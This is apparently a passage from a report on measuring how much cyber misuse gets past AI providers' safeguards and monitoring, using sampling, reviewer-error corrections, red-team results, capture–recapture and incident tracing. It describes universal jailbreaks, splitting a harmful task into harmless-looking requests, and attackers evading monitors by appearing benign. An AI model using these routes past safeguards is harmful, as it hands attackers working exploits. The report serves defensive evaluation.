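| Session | Monitoring blocks nothing in it | 3 of 5 missed |
| Campaign | Monitoring blocks nothing in it | 0 of 1 missed |
| Actor | The provider never suspends the account | 1 of 1 missed |

A provider could describe this as a miss rate of 0%, 60%, 70% or 100%. The request figure comes closest to measuring effective access, though it gives a trivial request the same weight as a finished exploit. The actor figure helps estimate how long malicious users keep their accounts.

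OpenAI argues that a high bypass rate for single requests doesn't necessarily give attackers serious help with a cyberattack, because such help takes dozens to hundreds of turns. If an attacker needs a new jailbreak for every turn and each works 90% of the time, the chance of getting through 50 turns is about 0.5%. This calculation doesn't hold if the attacker has a universal jailbreak, because the same method works on every turn.

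OpenAI found a jailbreak through automated testing and measured it on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's capability. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI made changes. Counting completed tasks is more informative than counting refusals, but the final 0% applies only to that jailbreak.

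### Why flagged traffic can't show what was missed

Suppose a provider handles 10 million sessions in a month, and its monitoring flags 10,000 of them and stops every one it flags. Reviewers read all 10,000 and find that 2,000 were harmful. The provider then knows that one flag in five was right, but it doesn't know the miss rate. Reviewers would find the same 2,000 whether monitoring missed 20 other harmful sessions, a miss rate of 1%, or 20,000, a miss rate of 91%.

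Medical researchers call this verification bias. If doctors give the definitive exam only to patients who test positive on a screening test, they will not find the sick people the screening missed, and the screening test will seem to catch every case.

The same bias can get into a test set. To evaluate how Fable 5.1's safeguards handle searches for software vulnerabilities, Anthropic sampled traffic from its monitoring probes and had a language model grade it. This is a reasonable way to compare how often different safeguards block offensive and defensive work. But if the probes miss some kind of harmful session, the sample will omit it, and the safeguards will look better than they are.

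### Sampling the traffic that monitoring didn't flag

The remedy is to review a random sample of unflagged sessions. In the example there are 9,990,000 of them. Suppose the provider reviews 50,000 and finds two that were harmful. Each reviewed session stands for about 200 others, so the estimated number of missed sessions is

9,990,000 × 2 / 50,000 ≈ 400.

Adding the 2,000 that monitoring caught gives 2,400 harmful sessions, so the miss rate is 400 / 2,400, or about 17%. Pooling all the reviewed sessions without weighting them would count two misses out of 2,002 harmful sessions and understate the miss rate as 0.1%.

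The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on two sessions. The 95% confidence interval for the true average count is about 0.24 to 7.2. Scaled up, that gives 48 to 1,440 missed sessions, or a miss rate of roughly 2% to 42%. Even if the reviewers had found none, the upper bound from the rule of three would be about 600 missed sessions, or a miss rate of 23%.

A larger sample would narrow the range but take a lot of work to review. If the provider reviewed 500,000 sessions and found 20 harmful ones, the range would shrink to between 11% and 24%. At five minutes per session, that review would take about 42,000 hours, or more than 20 people working for a year. The sample also doesn't show how many users were responsible for the 400 missed sessions, which could be anywhere from one to 400.

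Providers can already draw random samples of this kind. To forecast how often GPT-5.6 Sol would produce disallowed content, OpenAI sampled past ChatGPT conversations uniformly, had the new model rewrite the last answer in each and labelled the results automatically. It forecast, for example, that 8.6 of every 100,000 turns would break its harassment policy. The sample left out conversations with images and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The forecast also covered what the model produced before any classifier could block it. To measure the miss rate, a provider would instead look for harmful use that got past every layer.

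### Sampling more heavily from higher risk scores

Monitoring systems usually give each session a risk score and flag those above a threshold. Missed misuse probably tends to have scores just below the threshold, so the provider can review a larger share of those sessions. This is called stratified sampling. Suppose it splits the same 50,000 reviews as follows:

| Unflagged sessions | Total | Reviewed | Harmful | Estimated missed |
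|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher scores | 100,000 | 10,000 | 40 | 400 |
| Lower scores | 9,890,000 | 40,000 | 0 | 0 |

The provider scales up each group separately and adds the results. The estimate is still 400 missed sessions and a miss rate of 17%, but the 95% range narrows to roughly 13% to 40% because the reviewers found 40 harmful sessions instead of two. Most of the narrowing is at the bottom of the range; the top hardly moves because 40,000 reviews that found nothing harmful are still consistent with about 900 harmful sessions among almost ten million.

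Concentrating the review even more on high-scoring sessions would raise the top of the range for the miss rate. If the provider reviewed 45,000 high-scoring sessions and only 5,000 low-scoring ones, the data would be consistent with a miss rate of almost 80%, even if none of the 5,000 were harmful. To lower the top of the range, the provider has to review many more low-scoring sessions. If it reviewed 400,000 of them and found nothing harmful, the range would be about 13% to 22%.

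The large low-scoring group will also include sessions from any attacker who has learned to look harmless to the monitoring system. If the provider assumed that low-scoring sessions were safe and didn't sample them, it would miss the misuse it most needs to find.

### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Reviewers make mistakes too, especially if the provider uses a language model to get through 400,000 sessions. The Rogan–Gladen correction, a formula from epidemiology, adjusts for this. Sensitivity is the share of harmful sessions that reviewers recognise as harmful, and specificity is the share of harmless sessions that they recognise as harmless. Then

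true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the simple random sample, reviewers marked 2 of 50,000 sessions as harmful, or 0.004%. Suppose they recognise 80% of harmful sessions and wrongly mark one harmless session in 50,000 as harmful (a specificity of 99.998%). The true share is then 0.0025%, which means about 250 missed sessions instead of 400. The provider must also apply this correction to the number of harmful sessions among those flagged, which rises from 2,000 to about 2,500. The miss rate becomes 250 / 2,750, or 9%.

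| Reviewers' errors | Harmful, unflagged | Harmful, flagged | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 2,000 | 17% |
| Overlook 20% of harmful sessions | 500 | 2,500 | 17% |
| Overlook 20%, and wrongly mark one harmless session in 50,000 | 250 | 2,500 | 9% |
| Overlook 20% of flagged and 60% of unflagged harmful sessions | 1,000 | 2,500 | 29% |

If reviewers overlook the same share of harmful sessions in both groups, the error cancels out. The shares probably differ, because misuse subtle enough to get past a classifier may also get past a reviewer. The provider can measure the share that reviewers miss by mixing known harmful sessions, including subtle ones, into their work.

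False alarms are a bigger problem because harmful sessions are rare. If reviewers wrongly marked one harmless session in 10,000, they would produce about five false alarms in a sample of 50,000, more than the two sessions they marked in total. The formula would then give a negative number. A provider can catch most false alarms by having a second, more careful reviewer check every session marked as harmful. An automated reviewer with the same error rate would produce only about 40 false alarms in 400,000 sessions for people to check.

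### What the 91.5% refusal rate measures

OpenAI reports refusal rates of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its cyber jailbreak tests. These are among the clearest numbers any provider has published, but they do not establish that attackers get 8.5% of their requests past Astra.

The tests appear to be part of a set described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI used other AI models to write prompts that would jailbreak its earlier models, then gave those prompts to Astra. It says the earlier models' lower refusal rates are expected and don't represent how they perform on real traffic. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used in Astra's training, so it is less likely that Astra had just learned to recognise them.

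Choosing prompts in this way can exaggerate the gap between two models. Suppose two equally robust models each refuse 900 of 1,000 harmful prompts, and few prompts get past both. If a tester keeps only the 100 prompts that got past the first model, the first will refuse none of them and the second about 90. The difference between 59% and 91.5% therefore doesn't show how much misuse would fall, though Astra may well be much more robust than Sol. OpenAI reports that Astra also did better against attackers that adapt over several turns.

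The tests also leave out the classifiers, which would block some of the requests that the models didn't refuse, and they don't show what happens when an attacker keeps trying. OpenAI's multi-turn tests account for repeated attempts by counting the model as successful only if it withstands every attempt in a given budget.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) cites offline tests and internal and external jailbreak testing as evidence that Astra is more robust. OpenAI doesn't claim to have measured misuse in the field.

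### Classifier results in system cards

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's complete monitoring system flagged 80.6% of the harmful cyber examples in its test set and missed the other 19.4%. It flagged 94.8% of the harmful biological examples. The share of harmful examples flagged is called recall.

The test set mixes difficult cases from real traffic, conversations from OpenAI's investigations team and synthetic examples. The difficult cases probably make the monitor look worse than it is on everyday misuse. The investigators' cases could make it look better, because OpenAI had already found them. It isn't clear which effect is larger, so the real miss rate could be higher or lower than 19.4%.

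The results suggest that the two checks often miss the same examples. The prompt check caught 74.9% of the cyber examples, and the check on the model's answers caught 79.8%. If the checks had failed independently, together they would have missed about 5%. Assuming that the overall figure counts anything either check caught, they missed almost four times as much, and adding the prompt check to the answer check raised recall by less than one percentage point.

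The model's refusals and the monitor may overlap in the same way, and OpenAI measured them on different test sets. The share of harmful requests that get past both therefore can't be calculated by multiplying the 41% of jailbreak prompts that GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse by the monitor's 19.4% miss rate, which would give 8%.

Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5.1 "fully saturate" the company's test of harmful cyber requests, so the test is now too easy to reveal any remaining weaknesses. A perfect score is encouraging for the kinds of misuse in the test but provides little evidence about other kinds.

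Anthropic also defines harmful requests differently from how this report defines harmful use. It divides cyber requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. The test of harmful requests covers the first two for general users. High-risk dual use includes penetration testing, which Anthropic describes as part of security professionals' daily work. Blocking an honest penetration tester therefore counts as a success in the test, although nobody malicious lost access. A criminal's request for help with ordinary debugging is benign by this definition, even if the program is for an attack. To measure the miss rate, researchers would have to judge who was asking and why, which is much harder than judging what the request contains.

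OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, but this figure has a similar limitation. Some of the extra blocks probably stopped attackers, but others stopped defenders. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can hinder harmless users.

### Outside tests of safeguards

The AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute later found universal jailbreaks in every round of its tests on GPT-5.6, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks reported to it before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

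Four private companies tested Astra, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's internal testers, who could read the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies, did find new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits, and OpenAI took steps to block them. The outside companies had less information. Their result is still evidence that Astra has become harder to attack, but it depends on who the testers were and what access they had.

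Anthropic hired outside testers for Fable 5.1 and published how much work they did, which makes the results easier to interpret:

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone; four with a weaker model's help |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 automated and manual prompts | No output that an attacker could use as a weapon |
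| Gray Swan | An automated attacker on 24 scenarios with known flaws | No working exploits |
| Gray Swan | An automated attacker asking 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions | Useful answers to none of the harmful questions and two of the dual-use ones |

By the rule of three, no successes on 100 harmful questions gives an upper bound of about 3% on the success rate for questions of that kind. The bound for the 24 scenarios is 12%. The 6,700 prompts would give a much lower bound if they were independent, but many were probably variations on the same ideas.

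A bypass rate also gives every bypass equal weight, however serious it is. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the scale scores each jailbreak from zero to three on how much capability it adds, how widely it applies, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Added capability matters most, and a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond what other tools already offer gets the lowest score.

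The scale could help an evaluator separate trivial bypasses from dangerous ones, but the same jailbreak will get a lower score as other tools improve. Fewer bypasses rated serious from one year to the next might therefore not mean that the safeguards had improved. The Forum is taking comments on the draft until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then.

### Projects split into harmless-looking parts

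Trajectory Labs' testers reported 11 possible breaks of the safeguards. Anthropic reviewed them and found that one was permitted work on fixing a flaw. In the other ten, the testers had split a harmful task into defensive or educational requests that Anthropic's policy allows. When they stated the real goal, the safeguards blocked them.

Six of the ten sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers got one by using a less capable model for the steps that turned the material into an attack. An evaluator who counts requests would find that the safeguards missed nothing, because every request was allowed, while one who counts projects would find four that ended in an exploit with Fable 5.1's help.

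The value of that help is less certain. Anthropic expects less capable models to do about as well without Fable 5.1. It could check this by giving other testers the same tasks and the same number of hours with only the weaker model. Fable 5.1 would have added little if they also produced four exploits, but if they produced none, the safeguards would have a gap that no measure based on single requests could reveal.

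The same problem affects random samples of real traffic. Even careful reviewers will mark each part of a divided project as harmless if they read one session at a time. An evaluator should therefore also sample whole accounts and have reviewers read everything each account and any linked accounts did over several weeks. Such reviews take much longer, so the sample will be smaller. Seeded tests can help here too. Testers carry out complete projects on the live service without warning the investigators, and the evaluator records how many the provider notices.

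Some of OpenAI's business customers serve many people through one account. They can label each request with an end-user identifier, which lets OpenAI act against one person instead of the whole business. Without those labels, an evaluator might mistake unrelated requests from hundreds of people for one person's project, or fail to notice a project hidden among them.

### False alarms

A provider can lower its miss rate by flagging more sessions. In the stratified example, it could catch all 400 estimated missed sessions by also flagging the 100,000 sessions with higher scores. But it would then interrupt another 99,600 harmless sessions, or 249 for each additional harmful one. A miss rate therefore means little unless the provider also publishes its false alarm rate at the same threshold.

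Anthropic makes this trade deliberately. It sets its classifiers to block requests within a "safety margin", which includes some work it considers harmless, and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Fable 5.1 blocks less defensive coding than Fable 5 did, but more than Claude Opus 5 does. On most of Anthropic's products, blocked requests go to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so users whose harmless requests are blocked still get an answer, though of somewhat lower quality. OpenAI similarly lets users of ChatGPT and Codex retry blocked requests on a less capable model.

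A fall in the number of blocks can mean fewer false alarms or more missed misuse. *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi's commentary on that model's system card, reports that Anthropic's classifiers went from triggering on 42% of the tasks in a benchmark called FrontierBench to 5%. That was a large improvement if all the tasks were harmless, but if some weren't, part of the drop could have come from missing more misuse.

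An outside test of biological safeguards measured both failures to refuse harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, found that Astra's safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests they should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 1% to 4.7%. A provider could publish the same two rates for cybersecurity.

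Standard safeguards hinder defenders much more than the 4.7% figure suggests. OpenAI tested whether Astra would create proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks with standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. This helps verified defenders, but a malicious user with Blue access also gets more help than OpenAI's results on advanced requests suggested, since Astra with Blue fully completed only 3.5% of those. An evaluator should measure the miss rate separately for each tier, because requests that count as misuse on an ordinary account may be permitted on a verified one.

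### Time to detection

A miss rate does not show whether the provider stopped a session within a second or after a month. Time to detection, measured from the first harmful request to the provider's first action, does show this. It can be shorter than dwell time because a provider may block some requests long before it closes the account.

Suppose monitoring acts on 1,500 of the 2,400 harmful sessions in the example within a minute, another 300 within a day and another 200 within a month, and never acts on the remaining 400.

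| Time after the first harmful request | Sessions without any action | Miss rate at that time |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | 900 | 38% |
| One day | 600 | 25% |
| One month | 400 | 17% |

Which row matters depends on the harm. A next-day ban comes too late if the attacker can get a working exploit in an hour, but it may prevent most of the damage if the attacker needs several weeks of help.

Providers may prefer to publish the median time to detection, but usually they can calculate it only for misuse they detected. In the example, the median is under a minute for the 2,000 sessions that monitoring caught. It would be the same if monitoring had missed 4,000 sessions instead of 400. A table like the one above avoids this problem because its total includes the undetected sessions.

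### Traffic that providers don't keep

Random sampling doesn't work for customers with a data-retention exemption, because the provider has no stored data to review. Real-time classifiers can still block these customers' requests, but nobody can check later for what the classifiers missed.

Suppose the provider in the example also handles a million sessions that it doesn't keep. If missed misuse is as common there as in the rest of its traffic, about 40 more harmful sessions got through. If it is ten times as common, the number is 400, which would double the total. The provider can't tell from its sample which is true, so it should say what share of its traffic the estimate covers and not apply the estimate to the rest.

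Even when a provider can monitor requests, it may be hard to link related ones. OpenAI runs a separate system that checks for agents exceeding their instructions. The system checks each request sent through the API, but it can't join requests into one sequence when they lack a lasting conversation identifier, as some do. A misuse monitor with the same limitation would have difficulty detecting a project spread over many requests.

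Providers could measure some of this without keeping the text. A second, slower classifier could check a random sample of sessions as they run and save only its verdicts, although nobody could verify those verdicts afterwards. Testers could send known harmful requests through accounts with the same settings, which would give a bypass rate but not a miss rate. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations in its Cyber Verification Program store the data in cloud systems they control. If those organisations let reviewers examine a random sample, Anthropic could estimate its miss rate for them without holding the data.

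## Estimating how many malicious users go uncaught

Reviewing a random sample of unflagged traffic is the most direct way to estimate what monitoring misses, but only the provider can do it, and the reviewers have to be able to recognise misuse. Victims, security companies and criminal markets also reveal malicious users, independently of the provider's monitoring. Researchers can check how many of these users the provider had already caught and use that to estimate how many it has missed overall.

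A count of bans can't provide this estimate. Suppose a provider catches 400 of 1,000 malicious users in one year and bans 600 in the next. Any of these could explain the second year:

| Malicious users | Share caught | Bans |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 40% | 600 |
| 1,000 | 60% | 600 |
| 3,000 | 20% | 600 |

In the last row, detection has become much worse even though bans have risen by half.

### Anthropic's dataset of 832 banned accounts

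*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and Anthropic's investigators had identified the accounts. The researchers summarised what each user did and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

An account entered the dataset only if Anthropic caught it and knew enough about it to map its techniques. The second condition probably favours busy accounts, since an account closed after two requests would leave little to map. *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic's shorter summary, describes the 832 accounts as a subset of those Anthropic banned in that period but doesn't give the total. Calculating a detection rate would also require the number of malicious accounts that Anthropic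 didn't ban, which a list of bans can't provide.

The dataset is more useful for learning what the attackers Anthropic caught were doing. Of the 832 attackers, 560 used Claude to develop malware, while only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network. About 80% misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each attacker's risk score combines their profile, the model's contribution and the possible harm. Technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score, so a provider can't assume that its least skilled users are its least dangerous. This makes it harder to report effective access by actor type.

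The finding that attracted most attention was a rise in the share of accounts with at least medium risk, from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. It is possible to work out how much better it would need to have been to explain the whole rise. Among banned accounts,

odds of higher risk = true odds × (detection rate for higher-risk users ÷ detection rate for low-risk users).

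The observed odds rose from about 0.50 to 1.28, a factor of 2.5. If the true mix of users had stayed the same, Anthropic's detection rate for higher-risk users would have had to rise by that factor relative to its rate for low-risk users, for example from 30% to 76% while the low-risk rate did not change. That seems like a lot for half a year, so some of the rise in the odds is probably real. But a smaller improvement in detection, or a change in which accounts had enough detail to include, could still explain a good part of it.

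A change in the mix of banned accounts can't establish Guru and colleagues' further conclusion that the number of attackers using AI is growing, because the share of higher-risk users can rise while the total falls. Future figures will be even harder to compare with these because Anthropic has used the analysis to expand its detection of techniques associated with high risk scores. It will probably find more high-risk users next year even if attackers don't change.

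The analysis also treats each account as one actor. That may be reasonable for most of the 832, but it is badly wrong for organised networks. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports Anthropic's allegation that the Chinese company Moonshot AI sent requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period. Counting by account would make Moonshot 5,380 malicious users instead of one.

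### What threat reports show about actors and duration

AI companies also publish threat reports, which describe individual operations in more detail. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind the cyberattacks included a suspected Russian espionage operator, criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group, undergraduates at a Chinese university and one politically motivated hacker. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they aren't typical of misuse.

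The report gives some idea of how long attackers can keep using a model, as does an earlier set of cases in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Disrupts AI-Powered Cyberattacks Automating Theft and Extortion Across Critical Sectors* (2025):

| Case | Reported period | What the period covers |
|---|---|---|
| ShinyHunters affiliates | About three weeks | Attacks using one stolen API key |
| Politically motivated hacker in Europe | One month | A campaign run entirely on stolen API keys |
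| Russian-speaking criminal | About four days | Attacks on roughly 30 AI companies |
| Chinese actor targeting Vietnamese infrastructure | Nine months | The whole campaign |

Only the first row approximates a dwell time, because it tracks a single credential. A nine-month campaign could have used one account throughout or a new one every week. Closing an account also doesn't always stop the harm. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance system in Mali, but the finished system ran on local models, so the ban didn't affect it.

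A provider also has more chances to catch someone who stays longer, so averaging these periods would give a misleading dwell time. Suppose it has a 2% chance of catching an attacker on each day they are active. It will catch about 6% of attackers who finish within three days and 84% of those who need 90. If fast and slow attackers are equally common, 93% of those it catches will be slow. This matters because cyberattacks can be very quick. In one ShinyHunters case, the attackers went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud environment in about three hours.

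Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. One actor tried more than a dozen ways to reach a pre-release Claude model, and all of them failed. This is some evidence that the controls on the strongest models work, but Anthropic would report the same thing if another attacker had succeeded unnoticed.

OpenAI's reports have the same limits. IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes accounts that tried to develop credential stealers and a remote-access trojan (a program that gives an attacker control of someone else's computer). The models refused clearly malicious requests, and OpenAI saw no evidence that the models had given attackers new capabilities. By February 2026, OpenAI was reporting on romance scams and fake law firms, according to Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam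 campaigns* (2026).

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI reported on influence operations from Russia and Iran but didn't disclose how many accounts were involved (CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed*). The Iranian operation placed nearly 100 articles between July 2025 and October 2026, so it may have run for more than a year before OpenAI stopped it. The Russian operators asked ChatGPT to find events they could falsely take credit for, which is a good reason not to measure harm from attackers' own records.

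The November 2025 *AI Threat Tracker* from Google's Threat Intelligence Group likewise described selected actors and techniques. One case was experimental malware that called Gemini to rewrite its own code.

The number of cases a company publishes depends partly on how it expects readers to react. *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic's marketing* (Jones, 2025) argued that such disclosures had improved Anthropic's reputation and drawn attention to the power of its models. Another company might fear embarrassment and publish less. Differences between the two companies' published case counts would then reflect their communications policies more than their attackers.

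### Capture–recapture

Biologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then catching a second sample. If 40% of the second sample have marks, the first catch probably included about 40% of all the fish. Researchers can apply the same reasoning to two lists of malicious users.

Suppose a provider's own monitoring finds 400 malicious accounts in a year. Outside investigators, who don't use the provider's data, find 50, and 20 accounts are on both lists. The provider therefore found 20 of the outsiders' 50, or 40%. If it found the same share of all malicious accounts, the total is

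*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m* = 400 × 50 / 20 = 1,000,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the two lists and *m* is the overlap. The two lists together contain 430 different accounts, which leaves about 570 that nobody has found.

The estimate is imprecise because it depends on only 20 accounts that appear on both lists. The 95% confidence interval for the provider's coverage is about 28% to 54%, which gives a total between roughly 740 and 1,450 accounts. To narrow the range, a provider needs a longer outside list, since finding more accounts itself won't help much.

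Sampling error is usually a smaller problem than dependence between the lists. The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make an account more or less likely to be on the other. That is doubtful for attackers, because a careless one is easier for everybody to find. In the next example, the lists have the same lengths and overlap as before, but there are really 2,000 malicious accounts:

| | Careless attackers | Careful attackers | Total |
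|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious accounts | 500 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Found by the provider | 380 | 20 | 400 |
| Found by outsiders | 26 | 24 | 50 |
| Found by both | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The formula still gives 1,000 accounts and 40% coverage, but true coverage is only 20%. If the evaluator could tell careless attackers from careful ones, splitting the lists would reveal the problem. The provider found 20 of the 26 careless attackers that the outsiders identified and none of the 24 careful ones, so the upper bound on its coverage of careful attackers is about 12%.

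The lists can also be dependent because AI companies exchange intelligence about attackers with security firms and governments. If ten of the 20 overlapping accounts were on the provider's list only because an outside firm had reported them, removing those ten leaves 390 accounts on the provider's list and an overlap of ten, which raises the estimate to 1,950. The provider can make this correction only if it recorded who found each account first.

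Dependence can also push the estimate too high. A provider that bans some accounts within hours removes them before outsiders can notice them. If quick bans keep ten of the 20 overlapping accounts off the outsiders' list, that list shrinks to 40 and the formula gives 1,600 accounts instead of 1,000. The estimate also rises if the two sides look in different places, for example if the provider mostly catches people using their own accounts while outsiders mostly investigate resellers.

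Matching errors have a similar effect. An outside investigator may know an attacker by a server address or a nickname, while the provider knows the same attacker by an account number. If the evaluator misses four of the 20 matches, the estimate rises to 1,250. Both lists also have to cover the same period, because an attacker who started after one list closed could not appear on it.

With a third list, researchers can test whether some pairs of lists overlap more than expected and adjust for it. They still have to assume that no dependence links all three lists at once, and however many lists they use, the estimate will miss attackers whom none of the sources could ever find.

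In *Fishing for Phishes* (2007), Weaver and Collins applied capture–recapture to two reports of phishing sites over 80 days. One criminal may put up hundreds of pages, so they grouped pages with similar behaviour into scams and also counted the blocks of network addresses that hosted them. They estimated that the two reports together captured about 40% of scams but 80% of address blocks. An AI provider's estimated coverage could similarly differ by a factor of two between accounts and groups of linked accounts, so it should publish both estimates.

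### Tracing back from incidents

The evaluator can also start with cyberattacks that victims or investigators discovered, identify the AI accounts the attackers used, and ask the providers whether they had flagged those accounts before anyone told them. This gives the share of these attackers that each provider had already caught, which is 20 out of 50 in the capture–recapture example. The method relies on the same independence assumption as capture–recapture, but the evaluator doesn't need to know how many accounts the provider found in total.

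Suppose attackers used one company's models in 30 incidents. Investigators can identify the account in 24 of them, and the company had already flagged nine of those accounts. Its coverage is 9/24, or 38%, with a 95% interval from about 21% to 57%. Because the accounts in the other six incidents are unknown, the evaluator can only set limits on coverage across all 30. It is 9/30, or 30%, if the company had flagged none of the six, and 15/30, or 50%, if it had flagged them all.

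The evaluator has to define "flagged" beforehand. A provider that searches its records after an incident may find that a classifier had given the account a high risk score months earlier. If nobody acted on the score, the attacker kept their access. The evaluator should record separately whether the provider detected the account, blocked requests, or suspended the user.

The calculation should exclude incidents in which attackers ran models on their own machines, because no provider could have flagged that use. Genians, a South Korean security company, found signs that the hacking group Kimsuky had been experimenting with language models this way. Such incidents still matter when judging whether attackers have moved to other models. Incidents involving stolen keys should be counted, even though the accounts belong to innocent customers. The politically motivated hacker in Anthropic's September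 report used a tool that rotated between stolen keys, so the traffic blended in with that of the keys' owners. An evaluator who looked only for accounts that belonged to attackers would leave out this case.

### The South Korean bank intrusions

In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several South Korean financial institutions and stole customer data. The security company CrowdStrike published its findings on 7 October. The findings are unusually detailed because the attacker had left files on servers that anyone could access.

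According to The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks*, overlapping network addresses linked the intrusions to one server. The server held a file of Chinese-language instructions for Claude Code that mentioned a second address in Hong Kong. CrowdStrike found more open folders at that address, containing the histories of the attacker's AI sessions. The attacker had mainly used ARTEX, an open-source program from China that uses language models to test systems for weaknesses.

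The tracing identified tools much more successfully than people. The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026) reports that police identified 28 network addresses, most of which served to hide the attacker's real location. In one session, the attacker asked for help writing a résumé and gave a birth date that would make them 19, but later gave their age as 26. CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money.

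For a tracing study, the next step is to work out which companies could have flagged the attacker:

| Model | Reported use | Who could have flagged it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | Main model behind ARTEX, probably through a proxy or reseller | The reseller, or DeepSeek if it could separate the reseller's customers |
| GLM-5.3 | Some Claude Code sessions | Zhipu AI, or another company hosting the model |
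| Grok 4.6 | Some Claude Code sessions | xAI, or a reseller |
| Claude | Unclear | Anthropic, if any requests reached its models |

The last row is unclear because Claude Code can run on other companies' models. The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools*, a Reuters story, reports that the attacker asked Claude where criminals sell stolen Korean data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* also lists Claude among the models used. But both articles could be describing sessions in which Claude Code passed the questions to GLM-5.3 or Grok 4.6. If so, Anthropic never saw the questions, and the case should not count as a miss by its monitoring. The session files may record which model answered, and Anthropic could check its own logs.

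These accounts leave unclear whether any company had flagged the attacker before CrowdStrike's investigation. Anthropic hadn't responded to Reuters when the story appeared. The case therefore adds one attacker to a tracing study but no result yet. Knowing whether a provider had flagged this attacker would reveal little by itself. If a provider had missed the only attacker in the study, the 95% upper bound on its coverage would be 95%.

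The number of victims doesn't make the sample of attackers larger. Reuters counted at least nine banks that had disclosed attacks or that local media had reported as targets, and The Korea Times counted at least five affected lenders. If one person used the same accounts against all of them, the providers had only one attacker to find. Someone else may have attacked some of the nine, since CrowdStrike hasn't confirmed how many institutions this campaign affected.

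Other investigations have begun with similar mistakes by attackers. TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* reports that the research group OALABS recovered the working files of a novice who had used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to break into 14 organisations. The files contained more than 1,000 sessions, including records of policy violations (VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation*). Those records suggest safeguards reacted to some requests, but the attacker still breached all 14 organisations. CloudSEK found AI session transcripts on another attacker's server, again in a folder anyone could open.

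A study made up of such cases would mostly measure how well providers catch people who leave their files in public. If careless attackers are also easier for providers to notice, the study will overstate coverage. Evaluators could reduce this bias by starting from a complete list of incidents, such as every serious breach reported to a national regulator in a year, and reporting how many they couldn't trace. If they traced the attackers in only 15 of 200 breaches, readers would at least know that the coverage estimate left out the other 185.

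### Account prices and test purchases

Some malicious users buy access, and sellers have to attract customers. Researchers can therefore track prices and buy accounts themselves. The best-known studies of this kind are about social media and email.

For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Kurt Thomas and colleagues tracked 27 sellers of fake Twitter accounts for ten months and bought more than 120,000 accounts from them. They trained a classifier on these accounts, and it found several million others from the same sellers. Twitter then disabled 95% of them. In active months, the 27 sellers appeared to be responsible for 10–20% of all accounts that Twitter later flagged for spam.

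The purchases gave the researchers a sample of malicious accounts that didn't depend on Twitter having caught them. They also showed how long the intervention worked. Just after Twitter disabled the accounts, 90% of those the researchers bought no longer worked on arrival, but two weeks later this had fallen to 54%. If the price had stayed at the median of about four cents, the cost of each working account would have fallen from 40 cents to about nine.

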